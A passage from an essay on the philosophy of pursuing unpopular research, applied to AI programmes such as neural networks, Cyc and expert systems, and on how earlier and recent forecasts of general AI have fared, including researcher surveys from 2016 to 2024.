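The historian Thomas Kuhn used the word "faith" for this situation in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in his sense, is the framework of theory, methods and model solutions that a scientific community shares. Kuhn pointed out that a new paradigm has usually solved only a few problems when scientists have to decide whether to work on it. Copernicus's astronomy, for example, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's. An early convert trusts that the new paradigm will succeed with many large problems, knowing only that the old one has failed with a few. Kuhn wrote that "a decision of that kind can only be made on faith."

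Kuhn's notion of faith is looser than Buchak's, since it doesn't require the convert to stop looking for evidence on whether to commit. A crisis in the old paradigm makes scientists readier to switch, but Kuhn says they also need some basis for faith in the particular new one. That basis may be only a sense of its beauty, though Kuhn concedes that people who switch for beauty alone often turn out to have been misled. So his remark explains why somebody has to be the first to adopt a new paradigm, but it doesn't give a reason to choose any particular one.

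It also isn't clear that going first requires faith. The astronomer Erasmus Reinhold used Copernicus's models to calculate a popular set of planetary tables, published in 1551, without committing himself to the view that the earth moves. Pursuing the theory was enough to help advance it.

### Ten researchers and two methods

The best argument for pursuing something you expect to fail is that other people are working on the alternative. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, tells a story about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual the better chance, so every chemist uses X-rays, and they still have not found the structure.

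Suppose ten people using the popular method have a 60% chance of solving a problem, and nine would have 59%. One person using an unpopular method has a 5% chance. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, moving one person across gives the group a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.59) × (1 − 0.05) = 1 − 0.41 × 0.95 ≈ 0.61

The group does slightly better, although the person who moved will fail 19 times out of 20. Working on her own, she adds about two percentage points to the group's chance of success. She added only one before, because nine colleagues were already doing nearly everything the popular method allowed.

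The independence matters because if the unpopular method could work only in cases where the popular one works too, she would add nothing and the group's chance of success would drop to 59%. The group gains only if there is more than a 1% chance that her method succeeds and the popular one fails. A community that wants to diversify therefore needs methods that would fail for different reasons, and ten variations on one neural network may all fail for the same reason.

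Kitcher works out the best split more generally. He supposes that *n* people using a method have a chance of success of

*p*(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ)

where *p* is the method's chance with unlimited staff and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. To keep the algebra simple he also assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances add up. With *N* people in all, the best number for the first method is

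*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

With ten people, *k* = 0.5, and methods with *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.3, the formula gives an optimum of 5.7 people on the better method. The chance of success is 83% with six people on the better method and four on the worse, but only 60% with all ten on the better method.

Kitcher argues that ambition leads some scientists to choose the worse method. If whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone using the winning method is equally likely to get it, people will leave a crowded method for an empty one. In the example just given, prize-seekers settle with seven on the better method and three on the worse, which gives the group an 81% chance of success. They do much better than chemists who ignore the prize and all choose the method with the best prospects.

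But ambition doesn't always work. In the earlier case, each of the ten people on the popular method has a 6% chance of the prize, and a lone researcher on the other method would have at most 5%, so a selfish person doesn't switch. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people join. Switching alone then accomplishes nothing, so a large community can get stuck on one method. His remedy is the head of a laboratory, who can take a whole group along when she changes her mind.

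The models assume that researchers know how likely each method is to succeed and what their colleagues are doing. The philosopher Michael Weisberg reports on his University of Pennsylvania project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that he and Ryan Muldoon weakened two key assumptions slightly and found that the models behaved quite differently. So I would not put much weight on the exact splits, though the simple point about the tenth researcher still holds.

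In 2026 the lone researcher is anyone working on something other than large neural networks. Even someone who thinks larger networks are the best route to general AI has reason to want that researcher funded.

### Endorsement

A researcher who works on a long shot usually defends it at conferences and builds her plans around it. Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes Ellie, an entomologist who studies a brilliantly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn off predators, and she agrees that this is more likely. But hardly anyone is working on the idea that the moths use the colours to signal to each other, so she takes it up. She argues for it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true, though outside work she admits she doesn't believe it.

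Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude endorsement. Within her field, she is ready to assert the theory, feels obliged to defend it, reasons from it, shapes her research around it, and stays committed when evidence goes against it. Endorsement also requires that she not know the theory is false and that she aim to help the field as a whole. It can be rational to endorse a theory you think is probably false, but not to believe it.

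The fact that few people are working on the signalling theory gives her a reason to work on it, even though it is no evidence that the theory is true. This reason has to do with finding things out rather than with her salary. Fleisher's later paper *Pursuit and inquisitive reasons* (2022) calls such considerations inquisitive reasons and includes among them the fact that a theory is easy to test.

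One objection is that this account counts too many things as inquisitive reasons. If Ellie thinks better after lunch and a laboratory is near a good sandwich shop, she would seem to have an inquisitive reason to endorse whatever theory the laboratory works on. Fleisher replies that a reason must also conform to the standards of the activity. A chess player might win because moving his rook lifts his sleeve and reveals a frightening tattoo, but that isn't a chess reason for the move.

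I find the account persuasive for Ellie and her colleagues, and less so for people outside their field. Entomologists can discount what an advocate says in a journal. But an investor or a minister who hears a researcher assert that her method will produce general AI may think she believes it. Endorsement is suited to discussion within a field of research, so when she talks to people who will act on her words, she should tell them how likely she thinks the method is to succeed.

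Fleisher's formal version also has a gap. He represents commitment as extra value that a theory gains once a person has endorsed it, so that she doesn't immediately drop it when its probability falls. Nothing determines how large this extra value should be, and if it is large enough, she never drops the theory.

### Lakatos's test

Imre Lakatos tried to define when a line of research is going well without requiring researchers to quit at the first bad result. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) describes a research programme as a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by a protective belt of assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. For Newtonians, the hard core was Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, they kept the laws and looked for another planet that might be pulling on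 it.

Any programme can survive by protecting itself like this, so Lakatos judged programmes by what their repairs produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that neither its predecessor nor its rivals predicted, and some of these predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet some seventy years ahead, and the comet came back. Marxists, in Lakatos's view, predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised country, and explained afterwards why it had happened in Russia.

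Lakatos noticed another kind of decline, in which researchers end up solving only the problems that their own approach has created. They stay busy but get no closer to what they set out to do.

Lakatos did not tell people to leave a degenerating programme. New programmes may need decades to get going and old ones can recover, so he thought researchers could honestly stay, provided the record of successes and failures is public. Paul Feyerabend objected that a test without a time limit provides no guidance, because if it is reasonable to wait ten years for a recovery, it is just as reasonable to wait eleven.

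Research on human intelligence shows how wrong it can be to judge that a programme is degenerating. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, made that judgment about research explaining differences in average IQ between groups by their environment. In 1987 James Flynn showed that average scores differed massively between generations of the same populations, which heredity couldn't explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

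### Four programmes in AI

AI programmes mostly try to build things, so I will count an ability that a programme's rivals lacked as equivalent to a novel prediction. The hard core of neural network research was that intelligence can come from simple connected units that learn. The number of layers, the training method and the amount of data belonged to the protective belt. On this reading, Minsky and Papert's 1969 proof challenged the protective belt, because it concerned networks with a single layer of adjustable weights.

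Geoffrey Hinton began his doctorate in Edinburgh in 1972, when most of the field had given up on neural networks. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had lost confidence in them too and urged him to switch. Hinton has recalled asking for another six months to show that they worked, and then asking again. Unlike Ellie, a detached gambler, he believed there had to be a way to make them work, because he thought the brain learned by changing the strengths of its connections.

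Hinton's work produced little for more than a decade. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers to form useful internal representations. The method works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. In 1987 a network called NETtalk learned to pronounce written English, and in 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten postcodes. By the late 1990s, machines using LeCun's networks were reading more than a tenth of the cheques in the United States.

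Neural networks still went out of fashion again. Support vector machines, a rival method of learning from examples, had a tidier theory and did about as well on many tasks. In 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, who had helped invent them, bet his colleague Larry Jackel a dinner that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would be using neural networks like those of 1995. Vapnik lost, and Jackel lost a separate dinner bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why large networks worked. In 2004 a Canadian research institute began funding a small group around Hinton with a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Two years later, one of Hinton's networks misread 1.25% of a standard set of handwritten digits, against 1.4% for a support vector machine. In 2012 his students' network failed to include the right label in its top five guesses for 15% of the photographs in the ImageNet contest, compared with 26% for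 the runner-up.

Douglas Lenat was a more obvious person to back in 1984. He had already won a major prize for young AI researchers, and his program Eurisko had helped him win a national war-gaming tournament twice. He thought programs made stupid mistakes because they lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that people stay dead once they die. Through his project, Cyc, he set out to write that knowledge down in formal logic until the system knew enough to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By the time he died in 2023, his staff had entered roughly 30 million facts and rules over some 2,000 person-years. Cyc had paying customers, including a hospital, but it never learned to read well enough to replace the staff who entered knowledge by hand.

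Expert systems were less ambitious. They imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow field, using rules that programmers had got from the specialist. In a blind test published in 1979, outside experts approved 65% of the treatments that a Stanford program called MYCIN recommended for meningitis, a higher share than for any of the Stanford doctors it was compared with. R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon built to configure computer orders, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and was saving about $10 million a year. But the rules had to be rewritten constantly as products changed, and the systems failed badly on cases that fell just outside the rules. Most of the companies selling expert systems shrank or closed after 1987.

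Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Engineers were to design machines with many processors that would run programs written in logic and be able to converse, translate and interpret pictures. They built the machines, some with hundreds of processors, and the machines ran logic programs quickly. But they never conversed or translated as planned, and ordinary computers were gaining speed so quickly that few people wanted specialized ones. In 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone.

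| Programme | Aim | Money | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Machines that learn as brains do | Scattered grants, with no reliable total before 2012 | Since the 1950s, unpopular for most of 1969 to 2012 | The basis of today's leading AI systems |
| Cyc | Common sense written in logic | About $200 million | Since 1984 | A large database with some commercial uses |
| Expert systems | Specialists' decisions in narrow fields | Billions of dollars a year by 1988 | Mainly 1970s to early 1990s | Real savings, then a collapse in the market |
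| Fifth Generation | Intelligent computers based on logic | About $400 million | 1982 to 1992 | Working hardware without the intelligence |

### What the test would have shown at the time

Someone who applied Lakatos's test in 1975 would have backed expert systems and dropped neural networks, which had hardly produced a new result since Minsky and Papert's proof. By 1988 she would have approved of both. It was still too early to judge the Fifth Generation and Cyc, since neither had reached its target date.

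In 2002 the test starts to look useful, because it would have ranked neural networks well above Cyc. Cyc had taken several times the work first estimated, and it was not learning by reading. Its staff spent much of their effort on problems caused by having so many rules, such as keeping contradictory statements apart and finding the relevant ones quickly enough. That looks much like the decline Lakatos described. Neural networks had stalled, but they had read postcodes and cheques and had learned to play backgammon at nearly the level of the best humans. Outsiders could check these results, and hand-written rules did badly on most of the same tasks.

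Lakatos's test would not have ranked neural networks above support vector machines in 2002, and nothing in the record at that time suggested that neural networks were about to overtake everything else. They needed far more data and computing power than anyone then had. A programme can look as if it is degenerating because its idea is bad or because it lacks resources, and the test can't distinguish the two cases. Researchers could do so only by trying a larger network or by measuring how performance changed with size, as Kaplan and colleagues eventually did with their scaling laws.

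Expert systems raise a different difficulty, because Lakatos's test does not prevent the first-step fallacy. They were progressive by any fair reading in 1986 and did what their builders promised, but anyone who inferred that they would grow into general AI was committing that fallacy.

The test gives some guidance about which programmes deserve more funding, but usually only after ten or twenty years. In 1975, it would have offered only weak grounds for stopping Hinton's work and none for expecting him to succeed.

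### The stubborn people we remember

People often tell Hinton's story to encourage those whose views everyone else thinks are wrong. The story is weak evidence that such views are right, since relying on it invites survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted while overlooking the ones that didn't.

Suppose 100 researchers each spend thirty years on an unpopular method, and five succeed. Journalists interview the five, who all recall that their supervisors told them to stop, that they had trouble getting grants, and that they carried on anyway. The other 95 would say the same if anyone asked. Since persistence is equally common among the successes and the failures, learning that one of these researchers persisted doesn't change her 5% chance of success.

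Lenat persisted for almost forty years. The chemist Joseph Priestley never gave up the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Alexander du Toit kept working on continental drift in the 1930s, when physicists had apparently shown that no force could move a continent. Kitcher thinks it was good for science that Priestley and du Toit held out, although only du Toit turned out to be right. That seems right to me, and it means we should judge a decision to persist by what was known at the time, so du Toit's success doesn't make his choice wiser than Priestley's.

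The four AI programmes are a biased sample because they are all famous, either because they worked or because they cost a great deal of money. Hundreds of smaller projects ended when a grant ran out, and nobody has counted them, so the share of unpopular AI methods that eventually succeed is unknown.

Even without hindsight, the cases differ in cost. Funding a few neural network researchers through the lean years was cheap, while Japan spent $400 million on one design. The argument for dividing labour supports giving the tenth researcher a salary. It offers much less support for devoting a national programme to one long shot, because the money and people would otherwise go to several different long shots.

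### Does it help not to know how hard it will be?

The Dartmouth proposal was for one summer of research. If the researchers had known the work would take at least seventy years, some of them might have chosen another subject. The economist Albert Hirschman thought this sort of ignorance was often lucky. In 1967 he described a "Hiding Hand" that conceals a project's difficulties from its planners until it is too late to turn back. They then discover that they are more inventive than they supposed. One of his examples was a paper mill in East Pakistan that lost its supply of bamboo when the plants flowered and died. The managers had to find new sources, and the mill ended up with a more varied supply.

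Suppose planners expect a project to cost 10 and bring in 12. It actually costs 20, but it brings in 25 because they solve the problems along the way. If they had known the true cost but not the true benefit, they would not have started. Their underestimate of the benefit offset their underestimate of the cost. If the project instead costs 20 and brings in 8, both mistakes made it look better than it was.

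Hirschman based his principle on eleven projects. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested it on about 2,000 and found that Hirschman's pattern was rare. Planners who underestimated costs usually overestimated benefits too. When critics defended Hirschman, Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, agreed that benefits sometimes exceed costs in the way Hirschman described, but denied that this is typical. He thinks that ordinary optimism and the deliberate misstating of figures to get approval explain most projects better.

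These were capital investment projects, and Hirschman's argument might still hold for research. Unlike a railway, a research project can return fifty times what its planners expected. If 100 research projects cost 1 each, and 95 return nothing while five return 40 each, together they cost 100 and return 200, even though nearly all of them disappointed the people who started them. Someone who decided whether to fund them by counting the failures would wrongly turn them down.

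But a funder who knew these figures would pay for all 100 anyway, without being told that each project will probably succeed. Ignorance of the odds helps only where funders refuse to support projects that admit to long odds. Even there it does harm, because funders who have paid for promises tend to stop funding the whole field when the promises fail. The researcher with the unpopular method would do better to say that she has a 5% chance and that nobody else is trying it.

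## Do the failed predictions of 1956 to 2012 count against optimism now?

The founders of AI seldom said their work had only a 5% chance of success. Several of them named dates by which machines would match people. The dates passed without that happening, and sceptics have quoted the predictions ever since. They argue that if the leading experts of 1960 were so wrong about the next twenty years, nobody should trust the leading experts of 2026. To judge this argument, we need to know what the founders wrote and whether their colleagues agreed with them.

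### What the founders wrote

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. He also predicted that by then a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, that one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. Simon and Newell prepared the talk together and published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

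Simon had some evidence. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints passages in which he described a program that found proofs in logic, another that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and a computer that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications. A computer in Illinois was composing music in the style of Palestrina. He warned that successful examples were still very few.

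By 1967 no computer was close to the chess title. Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years late. The theorem took about as long. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open for some sixty years. Psychologists never adopted programs as the usual form for their theories. The music is harder to judge, because Simon didn't say which critics had to accept it. He also said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This is the nearest the talk came to a forecast of general AI, and it has no date.

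Simon, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky made the best-known forecasts of general AI itself:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989 | Wrong |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do any work a man can do | 1980 | Wrong |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines that may surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" | Minsky died in 2016, but he had said only "may" |
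| Good, 1962 | A machine that can design a better one and set off an explosion in science | 1978 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | A machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity | 2000 | Wrong, though he gave it only as more probable than not |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation, so about 1995 | Wrong |
| Good, 1970 | The same machine as in 1965 | 1984 to 2004 | Wrong |

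Simon's 1960 forecast seems to mean roughly what his critics take it to mean, although Muehlhauser, who read it in context, doubts that it was about general AI. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in work that machines do better. If one machine can do the bookkeeping of ten people or the digging of two, and machines are scarce, it makes economic sense to use them for bookkeeping and leave the digging to people. Simon himself distinguished what machines would be technologically capable of doing from what they would do economically.

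Good was more careful. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, guessed that if anyone built a useful artificial brain in the next century, it would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. He thought it "odds on" that someone would. The enormous number of neurons in the cortex made him less confident, and the speed of electronics and the wastefulness of evolution made him more confident. Good (1962) offered the year 1978 "for what it is worth". Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, gave a central date of 1994, 15 years later than the date he had guessed 11 years before.

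Good did much better on the method. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected the first such machine to contain a very large artificial neural network. It would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, and be fluent in ordinary language. This resembles the leading systems of 2026 far more than Simon's programs do, although Good also imagined artificial neurons that communicated by tiny radio transmitters.

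The most extreme forecast of the period may be fabricated. In November 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, according to histories that Muehlhauser cites. A researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach said that many of the article's other quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky may have said something similar, but the quotation is too doubtful to count as a failed prediction.

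### What the rest of the field thought

By the early 1970s, the founders' promises were costing the field money. In a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill concluded that no part of AI had yet produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He put much of the blame on combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program has to search multiplies with every step. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government responded to the report by ending support for AI research at all but two universities. It restored the funding in the 1980s.

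Lighthill was right that the results had fallen short of the promises. But the government was deciding what to fund, and a missed deadline is poor evidence for that decision unless the method has stopped producing results. Funders would have had less reason to be disappointed in 1973 if they had not believed the promises in 1960.

Most researchers did not share the founders' dates by then. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll from 1972 of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in AI or close to it. Michie gave the answers only as a graph. Muehlhauser takes the percentages from Firschein and colleagues (1973), who themselves described machines as "still remote" from human thought:

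| Computers with adult human intelligence in | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less (by 1992) | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years (1992 to 2022) | 32% |
| More than 50 years (after 2022) | 42% |

Almost three-quarters of the respondents thought that twenty years was too short. The 27% who disagreed were wrong. The 32% in the middle group were also wrong, unless the language models of 2022 count as general AI. The rest have been right so far. If the middle group's answers were spread evenly, the median respondent expected general AI in about 2014. If it arrives in 2034, that 42-year forecast will have been 20 years too short, a large error but much smaller than Simon's.

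The poll doesn't show that the field was equally cautious in 1960. Its respondents had seen twelve more years of difficulties, and an official American review in 1966 had found no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text. Still, some people were cautious from the start. Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications give no date. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

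Michie himself wrote that forecasters had no objective basis for their predictions and that he could only record samples of subjective opinion.

### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to find out whether those opinions had any value. They began with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster assigned a 50% chance. He also classified each forecaster as an expert, meaning someone who worked in AI or a related field, or a non-expert, such as a journalist.

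Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to forecasts of general AI. Expert forecasts were often fifty years apart and, as a group, resembled those of non-experts. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34%) put general AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

The groups are too small to support that conclusion. The two percentages could differ by 20 points through chance alone, so a real difference could easily go unnoticed. A similar spread of dates also doesn't mean similar accuracy. Experts and journalists might both favour twenty years, but experts might be better at judging when to say ten or forty instead. Nobody could test this in 2012, because most of the dates were still in the future.

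The data don't support the popular explanation that forecasts are bad because people predict general AI just in time to save themselves from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 forecasts by people whose life expectancy they could estimate. Only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Another explanation is that forecasters choose twenty years because it is convenient. It is close enough to make their work sound important, and too far away for anyone to refute the prediction during their careers. The cluster of predictions around twenty years fits this explanation, but non-experts clustered there at least as much, and most of them had no career in AI to protect.

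A person who always says that general AI is twenty years away may be sincere. Suppose she thinks it has a fixed 3.4% chance of arriving each year. Then whenever you ask her, the chance that it takes more than another twenty years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%. But on her view, the chance of sixty years without success is only 0.5³, or one in eight. If she said "twenty years" in 1960 and still says it in 2020 for the same reason, she has ignored some evidence that 3.4% is too high.

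### Why experts should find this hard

Armstrong and Sotala had a better argument for distrusting experts, which doesn't depend on the 95 forecasts. Psychologists have found that experts do well when a task repeats, when they soon learn whether they were right, and when they can break the problem into parts. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the result the next day and then makes another forecast. Someone who forecasts general AI in thirty years is predicting when a kind of machine that has never existed will be built, and may not learn for decades, if ever, whether she was right.

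Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind from insight. Grind is work that more people and money will reliably finish, and managers can often estimate how long it will take, at least for projects they aren't involved in. Insight requires a new idea. Mathematicians, for example, seldom tried to predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved, because they knew how unpredictable insight is. Armstrong and Sotala criticized people who predicted general AI from the growth of computing power for assuming, usually without argument, that only grind remained.

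Both points apply less strongly now than in 2012. Forecasters can test themselves on questions about next year's systems, which gives them some of the feedback they lacked. The scaling laws also turned part of AI research into grind, though they don't help with continual learning if that needs a new idea.

### Whose forecasts survive

The research group AI Impacts revised the same list, removing duplicates, summaries of surveys, forecasts that weren't about general AI, and repeated forecasts by one person within ten years. After a few additions, the revised list had 65 forecasts, as AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. AI Impacts did not repeat Armstrong and Sotala's tests on the revised list, partly because whether two graphs look alike is a matter of judgement.

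Converting a verbal prediction into a single year can shift it by decades. AI Impacts points out that people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but taking midpoints puts their predictions 50 years apart. By the same method, "within 40 years" can become 20 years and fall in the cluster.

AI Impacts also compared public statements with surveys of similar people. The surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, although about half of them showed no clear gap. We would expect later dates in surveys if people with exciting forecasts are keener to publish them, since surveys also include researchers who expect no general AI for a century and have little reason to say so unless asked.

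People also choose their field partly by what they expect from it. Among forecasts since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers working specifically on general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers. The general AI researchers may know more, or they may have been optimistic to begin with.

The earliest forecasts were unusually optimistic, even for this list. All six from before 1980 predicted general AI in less than 30 years, the list's median. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Later forecasters were not as overoptimistic, and those writing before 2000 looked about as far ahead as those writing after it.

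Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts by who made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. These three groups made 46 of the forecasts, or about 70%. (He counts another 29 as "other", which would bring the total to 75, so he presumably meant 19.) One of the founders of the institute that paid for the list belonged to the futurists' circle, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website the institute had created. Researchers with other contacts might have collected quite different forecasts.

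The list also doesn't support the common story that enthusiasts promised general AI in the 1960s and again in the 1980s. Its three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 all extrapolated computing power and had little to do with the boom in expert systems. The search missed at least one forecast. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) estimated dates for six milestones, ending with machines far more capable than any one person. Including it still leaves only a handful of known forecasts in two decades, too few to call a wave.

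Most of the forecasts on the original list have not failed. By Armstrong's reading, their median date was 2030, so at least half are still open. Armstrong and Sotala cite, for example, Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass Turing's test by 2029. Other forecasts have expired since they wrote, including one from 2011 that AI would replace scientists within a decade.

### Why the old forecasts are hard to score

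Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies of forecasts on other subjects made at least ten years ahead and commissioned a new study, but found it difficult to learn much from any of them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong. A 1964 forecast promised "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it isn't clear whether a chess computer would count. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 can be checked, and it was slightly too high, since the figure was about 370. Minsky's "substantially solved" is also vague, though any reasonable reading of it was false in 1995.

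Forecasters also rarly said how confident they were. If Simon gave his 1960 forecast a 95% chance, its Brier score is 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. If he meant 55%, it is 0.30, not much worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50%. Good's "more probable than not" could mean 51% or 75%, which would give his 1965 forecast a score of 0.26 or 0.56. Simon and Minsky do sound nearly certain, as critics usually assume the founders were, but Good doesn't.

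A fair score also needs a baseline. Anyone who answered "not yet" to every prediction of general AI would have been right throughout the twentieth century, whether or not they understood the subject. And few of these forecasters had much incentive to be accurate. Muehlhauser found that even the most famous long-range studies had apparently never included a later check of their own forecasts.

### Which claim the failures count against

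The missed dates are very weak evidence about whether general AI is possible. If it is possible but takes more than fifty years of work, Simon, Good and Minsky would still have missed their dates. On Davidson's assumptions, 64 years without success hardly raised the probability that it is impossible.

The failed predictions count more heavily against the claim that a particular approach will produce general AI. Simon expected general AI to come from programs that searched for solutions using rules of thumb, and decades of work on such programs did not produce it. That failure is not direct evidence against neural networks, which Good had preferred. But the founders' way of reasoning could mislead people about any method.

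Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tried to reconstruct that reasoning from the Dartmouth proposal of 1955. The Dartmouth organisers were used to solving complicated problems by making a simple model and improving it until it worked. Computers were already doing calculations that only very skilled people could do. Nobody yet knew that many things that are easy for people, such as recognising objects, would be hard for computers, so there was no obvious reason to expect English to be harder for them than arithmetic. Armstrong and colleagues think that the proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time, but that the organisers should have expressed more doubt.

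So the founders were capable experts in the field, and they still went badly wrong when they extended their successes to tasks of a different kind. A forecaster who infers from AI's progress in programming and mathematics that it will soon master all other intellectual work could be making the same mistake. But she is extrapolating less far than they did, because a single model now proves theorems, writes software and translates, whereas Simon had one program for proofs and another machine for electric motors. The old failures are a reason to ask for evidence about the untested kinds of work, but only a weak reason to expect AI to fail at them.

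The record bears most directly on dates. Suppose a group of experts announces that general AI will arrive within twenty years, and you give equal credence to two views of such announcements. On one, the experts know something, and their announcements come true 60% of the time. On the other, they know nothing, and general AI has a 10% chance of arriving in any twenty years. You would then give the announcement a 35% chance. After one earlier announcement has failed, your credence that experts know something should be

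(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

which lowers the chance for the new announcement to about 25%.

The table of founders' forecasts contains six clear failures, but they are far from independent. Both Simon's forecast and Good's of 1962 failed because nobody had built general AI by 1980. It seems fairer to count about two failures, one for the years up to 1980 and one for the years up to 2000, which puts the chance at 18%. Six independent failures would bring it down to 10%, and the experts' word would be worth almost nothing. These percentages are invented, but people who say that experts have been wrong about general AI again and again are in effect treating all six failures as independent.

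Even 18% is right only for a forecast that rests solely on the experts' word. Measurements, such as METR's of time horizons, deserve separate weight because none of the founders had anything similar. But the full discount still applies to the judgement that the measured trend leads to general AI.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that everyone should be much less certain of when general AI will arrive, not that it was further away than experts believed. Being less certain can move a forecast in either direction. Someone who gives general AI an 80% chance within five years should lower that, perhaps to 50%. Someone who is sure it will take between thirty and fifty years, and gives the next ten years a 2% chance, is relying on the same kind of judgement behind the founders' failed predictions. She should also spread her probability more widely, which means giving the next ten years more than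 2%.

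## Have forecasts since 2016 been too high or too low?

Recent forecasts are much easier to score than the founders' were. Since 2016, researchers have asked hundreds of people at a time precisely worded questions, requested probabilities as well as dates, and later checked the answers. Many of the questions were about the next year or two, so their outcomes are already known.

Most forecasters underestimated how capable AI would become. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, concludes that AI is improving faster than many experts anticipated. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports a finding by Stanford's AI100 panel that even five years ago, few people predicted where AI would be today. But some groups came much closer than others, and a few well-known people expected far too much. The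 record is also different for forecasts of AI's effects on society.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would reach various milestones. Her group repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The main question was when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than general AI because it includes physical work. Another question was when machines could take over every occupation.

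AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the dates for 2022 and 2023, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives those for 2024.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of doing all tasks | Years ahead | Even chance of doing all occupations |
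|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

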